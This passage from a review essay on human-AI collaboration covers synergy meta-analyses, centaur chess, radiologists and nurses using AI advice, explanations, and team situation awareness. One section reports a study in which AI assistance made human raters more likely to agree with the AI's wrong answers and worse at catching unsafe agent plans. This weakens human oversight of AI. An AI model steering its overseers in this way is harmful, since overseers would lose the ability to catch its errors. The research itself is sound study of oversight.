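These samples are small, so finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about a tenth of all the papers. Wrongly rejected abstracts are a greater concern because later steps are unlikely to recover them. The screening agent rejected about 13,000 records. If 2% of those rejections were wrong, about 260 papers were wrongly excluded before a full reading. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their checks were not independent and that models from different families may make the same errors.

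The results repeat the earlier pattern, although hardly any study appears in both reviews. People with generative AI beat people without it by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Of the 451 experiments, 54 also scored the AI alone, and across the 171 comparisons they provided, pairs fell 0.35 short of the better partner (−0.52 to −0.18). Removing 8 outlying experiments shrinks the shortfall to 0.20, which is still statistically significant. The intervals for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so the two reviews are not evidence that pairs are getting worse.

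The 54 experiments may not be typical. Researchers are perhaps more likely to test the AI alone when it could plausibly do the whole job, which would overrepresent strong AIs. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of the AIs in it are probably older and weaker than the AIs that compiled the review.

Division of labour now looks more promising. Experiments in which the human and the AI handled different parts of the task did better on both augmentation (*p* = 0.005) and synergy (*p* = 0.031), which fits the argument for letting each partner do what it does best. But the researchers tested many characteristics one at a time and did not correct for the number of tests. With ten unrelated characteristics, the chance that at least one would reach *p* < 0.05 by luck is about 40%. Experimenters who divide the work may also choose tasks that split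 neatly, which could explain part of the gain.

### Did people have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues, in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (*PNAS*, 2026), think the 2024 verdict is too pessimistic. They re-examined the 74 original studies and found that few gave people a chance to learn how to use the AI. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice. In only 10 of the 74 were participants told the right answer after each case (outcome feedback). Without this feedback, participants can see when they disagree with the AI, but not which of them was right.

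Berger and colleagues then compared the results of studies with and without feedback. The intervals below are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

| Design | Comparisons | *g* for synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
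| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The most certain of these results is that pairs did worse than the better partner when the AI explained its answers but people never learned what was correct. The whole interval for that result lies below zero. The result for explanations combined with feedback is positive but much less certain, because it rests on 24 comparisons and is compatible with anything from a modest loss to a gain of about half a standard deviation. The estimated difference between the two designs is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

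A plausible reading is that an explanation helps only if people can find out when to believe it. The data can't establish this, because none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The comparison is therefore between whole studies, which differ in many other ways. For example, researchers who give feedback may choose tasks where the AI's weaknesses are easier to spot. Berger and colleagues added the characteristics from the 2024 review to their model one at a time, and the effect kept the same direction in all 12 versions. This makes it less likely that one of those characteristics explains the effect, but unrecorded differences still could.

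There is also some evidence that averages hide learning. Most studies report only the average over all cases, which mixes people's early attempts with their later ones. In the three studies with usable data on each case, participants gradually learned to go along with a better AI when they had informative signals to learn from, but not when they had none.

Learning to go along with a better AI, however, raises the pair only to the AI's level. To do better, people have to learn which cases the AI gets wrong, so they need to see enough of its errors along with the right answers. Many jobs don't provide that feedback. A radiologist who clears a woman may learn two years later that the woman had cancer, and by then the radiologist is unlikely to remember the image or the software's score. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where Berger did the work, also treats generative AI as an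 open question in its announcement, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (idw, 2026). A chatbot could make it easier to tailor feedback to each person, but the 74 studies can't show whether that would produce synergy.

### Human-plus-engine chess

Chess offers nearly ideal conditions for learning. Every game has a clear result, players can analyse any move afterwards, and some people spent years learning to work with chess programs, known as engines. Chess also has an unusually long record of how human-engine pairs fared as engines improved.

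Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a computer. Between 2005 and 2008, "freestyle" tournaments allowed any mixture of humans and engines, and the mixed teams became known as centaurs. In the first of these tournaments, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, three grandmasters with computer support eliminated almost all their opponents, most of whom were computers. The exception was ZackS, a team of two amateurs, which won the tournament.

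Nickel (2014) wrote in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that centaurs had come out ahead of engines playing alone in those years, though the engines got many draws. Kenneth Regan found a less clear advantage in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. In 2013 he used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to assess 850 freestyle performances and about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. The freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the same move as Stockfish, but slightly less than an even share of the top places for smallest average error. Agreement with one engine is a questionable measure of quality, so the error figures probably deserve more weight.

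Nickel directed the 2014 event, in which 30 entrants could run any programs on any hardware. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against engines running alone, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. Counting a draw as half a win, they scored about 56%. They scored about 65% with White and about 44% with Black, and they had White more often. With an even split of colours, their overall score would have been about 54%.

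In almost a third of those games, the centaurs played a private engine running on powerful hardware and had no advantage, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

According to Nickel, a person could still help by choosing between moves that an engine rated as equal, comparing several engines, deciding which lines to analyze more deeply and preparing openings against a known opponent. But the person also used up time and made operating mistakes, while an engine alone could use every second of its opponent's thinking time.

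In one game from the event, Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check available, but his engines rated it as no better than a draw. He trusted them and chose another move, which led to a level ending. His opponent, William Fuller, had seen that the check was strong because he was using a different engine. Günes might have won if he had compared more engines, but he had only a few minutes to decide and no obvious reason to doubt the ones he was using.

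Intagrand, a centaur team made up of Anson Williams, its leader, and several helpers, won the 2014 Freestyle Battle (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). In a similar event in 2017, an engine came first and the best centaur came third. In the TalkChess forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a player gave the draw rate as 89% and attributed most of the blunders to mouse slips, which only the human in a centaur can make.

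Some chess players still believed that a centaur, a human playing with an engine, was stronger than an engine alone. A contributor to ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* argued that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, had beaten only the best engine. He thought a human with good hardware and deeply prepared openings would have been a much harder opponent.

Correspondence chess should suit a player who works with an engine, since games last for months and the rules allow engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how a player could once improve on an engine's choice. In one game, engines of the time favoured castling, which would have left him a pawn up in a drawn ending. He had prepared a rook move that led to a winning ending too far ahead for the engines to find. He won a 1996 tournament with nine more wins than losses,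 but he won the 32nd world championship with only two more, and one of his wins there came from a clerical error. He blames the scarcity of wins on newer engines, which use neural networks to evaluate positions.

Wins have become even rarer. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts draws at around 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments, which has led organisers to test a scoring system that distinguishes between kinds of draw. The 34th world championship final began in December 2024. Tani (2026) wrote in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of its games had finished by August 2026, all of them draws.

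Draws between centaurs (human-engine pairs) don't prove that the human contributes nothing. Both sides have a human, and if nearly perfect play always leads to a draw, even a helpful human can't produce wins. Tournaments between centaurs and engines are better evidence. In those, the centaurs' advantage went from clear to slight to absent in about twelve years.

The economist Tyler Cowen had promoted the centaur as a model for future work, but in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) he wrote that engines had been too strong for years for the human's part to make sense. The human had largely decided which engine to follow when several disagreed. That choice matters again because engines now work on quite different principles, but a program makes it. Researchers combined up to ten AI systems, starting from AlphaZero, and the combination played better than AlphaZero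 alone, so combining different kinds of players was still useful without a human.

In a comment that avturchin (2018) reposted in *Gwern about centaurs*, the writer Gwern estimated that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at most in Go, and concluded that nobody should count on human-AI partnerships to protect human jobs. A reader objected that chess and Go have limited options and no hidden information, unlike most of what people do. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had been happy to generalise from chess when it favoured humans.

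Chess shows that skill, motivation and clear feedback are not enough to preserve a pair's advantage once the machine is far ahead. But both partners see the whole board, so the person has no facts that the engine lacks. A doctor, by contrast, may know that a patient has stopped taking her tablets, and a manager may know why a customer is angry. How long this advantage in knowledge lasts depends partly on whether anyone gives the machine the same information, which is separate from how well it reasons.

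### What the measure leaves out

Philosophers have questioned whether synergy, or complementarity, is the right goal. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, first point out that it is relative to how well each partner does alone. A poor reader and a poor program can achieve it by doing slightly better together, while an excellent pair fails if the AI alone is a little better. If the human gets 55% right, the AI 57% and the pair 60%, the pair achieves synergy. If the figures are 85%, 97% and 96%, it does not, though patients would be better off with the second pair.

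Synergy on average can also hide losses for some groups. Suppose a clinic sees 900 patients with a common form of a disease and 100 with a rare one. These invented figures are the numbers it diagnoses correctly:

| | Common form (900) | Rare form (100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 765 | 75 | 840 |
| AI alone | 810 | 80 | 890 |
| Together | 828 | 70 | 898 |

The pair does better overall than either partner, but patients with the rare form would be better off with either of them alone.

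A yes-or-no verdict on synergy also leaves out the size of the gain and what it took to achieve it. A gain of half a percentage point counts as a success even if the person has to spend twice as long on every case or undergo months of training. Ferrario and colleagues want researchers to report demands like these and to aim for what they call *efficient* complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a point of accuracy is harder to gain near the top of the scale. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, whereas going from 60% to 61% removes one error in 40. They also suggest weighting errors by their consequences, so that preventing a few very serious ones counts for more.

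Another limitation is that synergy can be measured only on past cases with known answers. A doctor seeing a patient can't tell whether the pair will do better on that case. The result may also stop holding when the software or its users' habits change.

Ferrario and colleagues therefore propose treating past synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable. Other evidence would include whether it holds up after updates, whether the measure captures what matters for the task, and how well the institution trains and supervises the people involved. Someone affected by a decision, such as a patient or a student, could then judge whether accepting it is reasonable.

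This suits the patient, who wants to know whether she can believe her diagnosis. It is less useful to a hospital choosing between arrangements, because a reliable pair can still be less reliable than the AI alone. The hospital still needs to compare the pair with the AI alone, though that should not be the only comparison.

Some joint work has no such baseline because at least one partner can't do the task alone, so the 2024 review had to leave it out. For example, a blind person might use a chatbot on her phone to read the dose on a medicine packet. She can't read the label and the chatbot can't take the tablets, so neither can finish the task without the other. The reviewers also warn that the tasks and ways of working researchers choose to study may not resemble what people do with AI outside the laboratory. Experiments that need a score for each partner alone will favour tasks that each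 can do from start to finish, where a partner is least needed.

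## Why do people lose what the AI could add, and what helps?

Usually the AI offers an answer and a person decides, case by case, whether to follow it. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means ignoring it when it is right.

If people trust the AI more in general, they override fewer of its right answers but also accept more of its wrong ones, and trusting it less has the opposite effect. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and a person overrides it on 20 cases picked more or less at random. About 16 of her overrides will replace a right answer and only 4 will fix a wrong one. If she never overrides it, she keeps all 80 right answers but corrects none of the 20 wrong ones. To improve on the AI, she has to override it mostly when it is wrong, which takes what Woods called sensitivity. Her criterion, meaning how readily she accepts its answers,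 is separate. Many of the remedies researchers have tried seem to shift people's criterion without making them more sensitive.

Psychologists studied overreliance long before current AI. In the late 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues described *automation bias*, first in highly automated cockpits. Pilots sometimes followed a computer's wrong indication, and sometimes missed a problem because the computer had not flagged it. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it would do better than their own judgement.

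### Radiologists and a more accurate AI

In a large radiology experiment, experts gave the AI too little weight and still let it mislead them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospital system. The AI, a research model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, estimated the probability of each of several conditions from the image alone.

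The researchers varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). Every radiologist worked under all four combinations. For each chest condition, they gave the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by how close the radiologists' answers were to the average opinion of five chest specialists.

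The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its probabilities, the average gap between their own estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but they took 4% longer and were no more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, cut their average error by 4%. For example, a shadow on an X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood, and knowing whether the patient has had a persistent cough helps to tell which.

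AI help had no effect on average because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was nearly sure that a condition was absent, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. They also did worse with it on cases where, reading alone, they had been confident that the condition was absent. A person who combines information correctly can't lose accuracy on average by getting more of it, so the radiologists were making some systematic mistake.

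The results don't fit explanations based on weak incentives, distrust of the AI or fear of liability. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group of radiologists a $120 bonus that became more likely the more accurate they were, and it made no significant difference. Only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate. Radiologists also lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that nothing was there, whereas fear of liability might have made them willing only to raise them.

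To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation:

log-odds with the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (her log-odds without the AI)

An ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to what she has already seen. The researchers compared this with a version in which she counts the AI's whole prediction as new evidence, as if it came from a separate test of the patient and not from the X-ray she has just read. The second version fitted the data much better, with estimates of 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. Radiologists therefore gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own. They also showed the correlation neglect of the formal model described earlier. Their weight on the AI is close to the 0.285 that Kong and colleagues estimated for online workers answering exam questions.

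A hypothetical case shows how these two mistakes interact. Suppose that 20% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist puts this patient's chance at 10% and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is above the usual rate, she takes it as a sign of disease. If she gave it full weight, she would move to 16%, and with the estimated weights she moves to about 14%. But if the AI's estimate was higher because of a shadow that she had already examined and judged harmless, she should have stayed at 10%. Underweighting the AI keeps her closer to 10% in this case, but makes her less accurate whenever the AI detects something she missed.

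The researchers then sorted the cases by how treating the AI's prediction as new evidence should affect a reader. The average error, measured as the distance between the reader's probability and the panel's verdict, was 0.22.

| Treating the AI's view as all new moves her | Share of cases | Actual change in error with AI | Change for an ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
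| The right way, but further than it should | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| The wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The actual changes almost exactly cancel when weighted by their shares. An ideal reader would have cut the error by about 0.08, roughly a third of the average error.

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who improved, but Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically were more likely to improve. This agrees with the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, where the main problem was people's overconfidence in their own research.

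If radiologists can't learn to combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment, it may be better not to show them the prediction. The researchers worked out who should decide each case of airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), assuming a radiologist's time costs $10. If missing a case costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly everything. As that cost rises, radiologists should take part in up to 51% of cases, but in most of those they should work without seeing the AI's prediction, even though an ideal reader would nearly always do better with it.

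These figures apply to one image-only model from 2019. A current AI that could also read the clinical history would leave radiologists with less private information, and probably with fewer cases. The specialists on the panel also had the history, which made the comparison harder for the AI. The experiment did not test whether training would correct the errors, which matters because the ideal reader gained so much.

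### Assistance that spreads the AI's mistakes

A person who checks an AI's work is there to catch its mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports how well people do this with and without help. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items, such as factual questions and plans by AI agents that might be unsafe. Three raters judged each item in each of three conditions, one unaided and two with AI assistance, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

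Unaided people got 62.5% of the items right, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. They often succeeded on different items:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the *opportunity*, because on those items the human answer would correct the AI. They call the 15.5% the *risk*, because on those items the human answer would replace a correct AI answer. A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either party has it, would reach 78.0% accuracy. Its gain over the more accurate party always equals the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. People also gave a better second opinion than another AI did. The errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and those of either model.

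The size of the opportunity partly reflects the researchers' decision to keep only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that people would have something to add. A stronger model would leave people less to add.

They tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered three candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each but without showing its confidence. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

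| Assistance | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

With either method, people agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. The second method raised their overall accuracy but made them less useful as a check on the AI. The opportunity with Gemini fell from 13.2% of items to about 8%, so a perfect router would reach roughly 71% with assisted raters, compared with 76.6% with unaided raters. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the candidates and to 84.9% with the smaller questions.

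Both designs gave people less to do than the researchers intended. The three candidates were meant to help raters notice a better alternative, but on one set of conversations, when Sonnet's favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, only 16% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one. The smaller questions were meant to draw on people's knowledge where the AI was unsure, but on questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers and left no blanks in 86.5% of sessions.

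Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of the three conditions was observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain some of the change. The assisting models also could not search the web, whereas the benchmark models could on two of the datasets. On one of these, a set of factual questions, raters who saw the candidates scored 26 points lower than unaided raters, and the lack of search may account for some of that gap. The radiology experiment randomised its conditions, so it gives stronger evidence of the effect of advice, but it used a much older AI.

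Combining the answers afterwards captured almost none of the possible gain. The team tested 260 combinations of dataset, AI, assistance and confidence measure, with several routing rules for each. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, it averaged 0.3 points below the better party alone. Routing requires good signals of when the AI is likely to be wrong, and the available ones were weak. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For agreement among the human raters, the figure was only 64%. Assistance may make routing harder, since people who worked through the smaller questions reported more confidence and the router chose their answers more often. In the fact-checking experiment, routing had beaten the AI alone by 1.6 points, but there the researchers had calibrated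 the AI's probabilities on the same kind of statement.

### Explanations

The most popular remedy has been to have the AI explain its answers, in the hope that people will reject an answer whose explanation makes no sense. In early studies, explanations raised people's accuracy. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was much better than the people, so anything that led people to agree with it would raise their scores. In every study, the AI alone would have done better than the people who used its explanations.

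They therefore ran an experiment in which people and the AI were about equally good at the tasks. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. Workers learned after every item whether they had been right. The bonus for reviews required more than 90% accuracy, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

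One group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, and others also supported its second choice.

On the beer reviews, people got 82% right alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations didn't significantly add to this gain. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. This can happen with the written arguments because experts had prepared a plausible case for each answer, including the wrong ones, and a good argument for a wrong answer is persuasive.

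Better explanations didn't solve this, whether a person chose the highlighted phrases or the explanations gave the case for both answers only when the AI was unsure. The second change made people less inclined to follow an unsure AI, but their accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because they could doubt the AI without knowing the right answer. Even so, on the beer reviews, 70% of people given the most elaborate explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

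The exception was the book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 5% on the items the AI got wrong. Most people working alone found those items easy, so they could probably see that the AI was mistaken and learned to discount it. This suggests that an explanation helps people who already know enough to judge it. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, start from that idea and reach a more favourable conclusion about explanations. They argue that when an AI doesn't explain its predictions, people find it hard to check them against what they know about their own field. The online workers in Bansal's experiment had no specialist knowledge to draw on, so the two results may be compatible.

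Explanations did no better than a confidence figure here, even though every worker also got outcome feedback, which had looked promising alongside explanations in the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues. If an AI's confidence is reasonably accurate, the AI should show it before anyone spends effort on explanations. An AI could also show its evidence without its verdict. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Rishub Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they received its search results and evidence without its conclusion.

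### Deciding before seeing the advice

Explanations encourage people to think harder but don't require them to. A *cognitive forcing function* is an interface feature that does, for instance by withholding the AI's answer until the person has given their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that such features reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations did.

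They also found that people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. A company that picks the design its users prefer may therefore pick one that leads them into more mistakes. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more than others, so the staff most likely to accept advice without thinking may gain least.

Committing to an answer first protects a person's own judgement from the AI's influence, but she still has to combine the two answers. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then assessed the same patients again with it. The estimates of how radiologists weighed the AI's answers combine this group with 33 others, who saw each patient with and without the AI at least two weeks apart. Overall, radiologists gave the AI's answers too little weight and treated them as independent of their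 own. This is only weak evidence about committing first, because the researchers did not report separate estimates for each group. It does suggest that radiologists would need to learn to weigh the AI's answers as well as to form their own.

People also need to accept the AI's advice when it is correct. If people who commit to an answer before seeing the advice then reject correct advice, the errors this adds may cancel out those avoided by reducing overreliance. A hospital that tries this approach should count both kinds of error.

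### Knowing where the AI is weak

A person can override an AI in the right places if she knows what kind of case it gets wrong. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*. Participants supervised a changing process with the support of an AI. Beforehand, the researchers told one group, but not another, about a specific weakness of the AI so that its members knew where errors could occur.

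The informed group performed better, and its advantage was largest when the AI made a mistake. Participants who knew about the weakness did not trust the AI less once they had worked with it. A second experiment with a heavier workload gave the same result. It also included a group that worked without AI, which did worse than those who had AI support.

This differs from the pattern with explanations. When people know where the AI is weak, they can look closely at those cases and keep following it on the rest. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) makes the related point that such guidance should help most when people and the AI are good at different kinds of cases.

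The method works only if somebody knows the weakness and can describe it in terms a user can recognise on the job. A nurse can use the warning "misses slow changes in heart rate", but not "is wrong on 8% of patients", because she can't tell which patients those are. The weakness may also change when the developer updates the model, and an outdated warning would direct people's attention to the wrong cases. Rieger's participants had only one weakness to remember, so the experiments don't show how people would cope with a long list.

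### Testing the pair on misleading advice

One way to find such weaknesses is to test people and the AI together on cases where the AI is wrong. David Woods, who warned in 1985 that a person filtering a machine's answers might do worse than the machine alone, has since run such a test with two colleagues. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assess 10 past intensive care cases and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10.

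The researchers compared four set-ups: no AI, an AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, AI annotations highlighting relevant data in the patient's readings, and both together. They chose cases on which the AI's predictions ranged from very good to badly misleading. They measured how well the nurses' ratings separated patients who were heading for an emergency from those who weren't.

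AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that nurses did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. If unaided nurses rated their concern an average of 4 points higher for emergencies than for other patients, a 60% improvement would widen that gap to 6.4 points. A 100% loss would leave them equally worried about both groups, and a 120% loss would leave them slightly more worried about the patients who were safe.

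Unaided nurses easily handled many of the cases that misled the AI. The two therefore had complementary strengths, but the nurses lost their advantage when they saw the AI's misleading percentage. Adding annotations to the percentage made no significant difference, and annotations alone had similar but weaker effects in both directions. In follow-up analyses, the nurses did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. The researchers conclude that the AI had changed how the nurses thought about the patient, and that the nurses had not stopped trying or handed over the decision.

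The average effect of such a tool depends on how often it misleads. If every case were either one of its best or one of its worst, the figures above imply that nurses would do better on average with the tool as long as the worst made up less than about a third. A hospital that looked only at the average would then approve the tool, even though its nurses would now mistake some emergencies they used to catch for routine cases. Morey and colleagues therefore ask that, before anyone deploys an AI in a safety-critical job, evaluators measure people and the AI together and report separately on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly.

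Most of the nurses in this study were students, and they judged written records without a patient in front of them. A nurse on a ward could go and look at the patient, which might correct some of the misleading predictions, but a low percentage could also lead her not to go.

Testing of this kind is slower and more expensive than running an AI alone on a benchmark, and no set of cases will include every way the AI can fail. The researchers therefore warn against fixing each failure as it turns up and then treating the tool as safe. They would put more effort into helping professionals notice unexpected failures and recover from them while they work.

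## How do the two keep a shared picture of the situation and of each other?

A professional can catch an AI's unexpected failure only if she is following the situation and knows roughly what the AI is doing about it. An X-ray stays the same while a radiologist and a program look at it, but in a control room, a cockpit or a long project, new facts keep arriving, and the person and the AI learn different ones.

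### Three levels of awareness

Most research on this problem builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 account of situation awareness. She divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and anticipating what will happen next.

An ambulance dispatcher might share her work with an AI agent. She talks to callers, crews and hospitals, while the agent tracks the vehicles, plans routes and proposes which crew to send. The dispatcher sees that ambulance 4 hasn't moved for six minutes (level 1). She realises that it is stuck at a closed bridge (level 2), and she expects that help will reach the patient too late unless she sends another crew (level 3).

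The higher levels also direct the lower ones, as Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*. For example, a dispatcher who expects trouble near the bridge will look there first.

Separating the levels helps identify what went wrong. A dispatcher who never noticed the stationary ambulance may need a clearer map. If she noticed it but assumed the crew were treating someone, a clearer map won't help, and she needs to see what each crew is doing. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an American expert committee concerned mainly with military operations, cites 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. Because this counts only studies that found the link, it doesn't show how often others failed to find it.

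### What both partners need to know

Describing two people working together requires two further ideas. *Team* situation awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness her own job requires. *Shared* situation awareness concerns only the facts that both jobs depend on. The dispatcher needs to know that a caller is panicking, but the agent may not need to. The agent needs the traffic speed on every road, which would overwhelm the dispatcher. Both need to know which crews are free, which roads are closed and which hospitals are taking patients.

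Suppose there are ten such facts at some moment, and an observer who knows the truth compares the dispatcher's picture with the agent's:

| Outcome | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 6 | Both have ambulance 2 as free. |
| One right | 2 | The dispatcher has heard that the bridge is closed, but the agent still plans routes over it. |
| Both wrong, in different ways | 1 | Ambulance 7 is at the depot. The dispatcher thinks it is at a hospital, and the agent's map puts it on the ring road. |
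| Both wrong, in the same way | 1 | Both have City Hospital as open, though it stopped taking patients an hour ago. |

The two agree on seven of the ten facts, but both are wrong about one of the seven, City Hospital. If they compared notes on all ten, they would find the three discrepancies and could look into them. The comparison would not reveal the error about City Hospital, and their agreement would probably make the dispatcher more confident about the hospital. She would learn the truth when the hospital turned a crew away, or when somebody checked with a source that neither partner had used.

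Identical errors usually have a common cause. Here, the dispatcher and the agent might have relied on the same out-of-date status page, like the two pilots whose airspeed dials agree because they set both from the wrong card. If each independently got 10% of facts wrong, both would be wrong about only 1%, and not always in the same way. If both copied a page that got 10% of facts wrong, they would make the same errors on that 10% and never disagree.

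When both partners get their information from one source, many discrepancies between them disappear, but they can no longer notice an error by comparing what each has. For the facts that matter most, the dispatcher needs an independent check, such as a phone call to the hospital.

### Whose awareness is it?

From 2006 onwards, Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues developed a different account, distributed situation awareness. They attribute awareness to the whole system of people and equipment, much as Hutchins attributes memory for speeds to the whole cockpit. The partners can have different pictures as long as these are compatible, but they need to pass each other the right information in a form the recipient can use. The dispatcher doesn't have to know where ambulance 7 is if the agent has its position and she can get it in time.

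The two accounts are closer than their names suggest, since neither requires everyone to know everything. They differ over information that is on a screen but that nobody has noticed. Suppose the map shows an ambulance heading for the wrong address while the dispatcher is on the phone. On Endsley's account, the dispatcher is unaware of the error, while on the distributed account, the system holds the information but hasn't delivered it to the dispatcher.

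The distributed account helps a designer decide where each fact should go. Endsley's is better for judging whether the dispatcher could make a good decision now or take over from the agent, which matters more if she is responsible for the outcome. The National Academies side with Endsley and stress that it isn't enough for some members of a team to have information if the member who needs it doesn't.

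Gao and colleagues try to combine the two. They start from the perceptual cycle, in which a person's picture of the world leads her to look for certain things, and what she finds changes the picture. Their model gives the AI the same kind of cycle and adds a third for the team. In the team's cycle, the partners form a joint understanding from what each passes on. That understanding leads to a plan that gives each a task, and their actions change the world or reveal more about it.

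The model is a theoretical proposal that the paper doesn't test. Its main contribution is to treat the AI as a partner that needs to be informed. Gao and colleagues object that most earlier frameworks covered only the human's awareness or only the AI's. In the dispatch room, a human-only analysis would find no problem with the dispatcher's awareness, because she knows the bridge is closed. It would miss that she never told the agent, which is why crews are still heading there.

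### What it means for an AI to be aware

Researchers usually mean something modest when they call an AI "aware". The National Academies use "self-awareness" to mean only that an AI system can track its own performance and limits, and note that this implies no consciousness. They say both partners need to keep track of the task, each other and themselves. For instance, the agent might need to register that the dispatcher is busy with a call and that its own traffic data are ten minutes old.

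Endsley's levels suggest a practical test. The agent is aware of the bridge closure if its data include the closure, its routes change because of it, and its predicted arrival times allow for it. An agent built on a language model may pass the first part but fail the second, planning a route over the bridge even though the text it is working from includes a message about the closure. Researchers can check for this by changing a single fact and seeing whether the plan changes as it should.

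To coordinate with an agent, people need to know which facts it will act on, but they don't need to know whether it has conscious experience, which this test doesn't measure. They also need to check that the agent has taken in the messages it receives, because people often assume this of a partner.

### Measuring the picture

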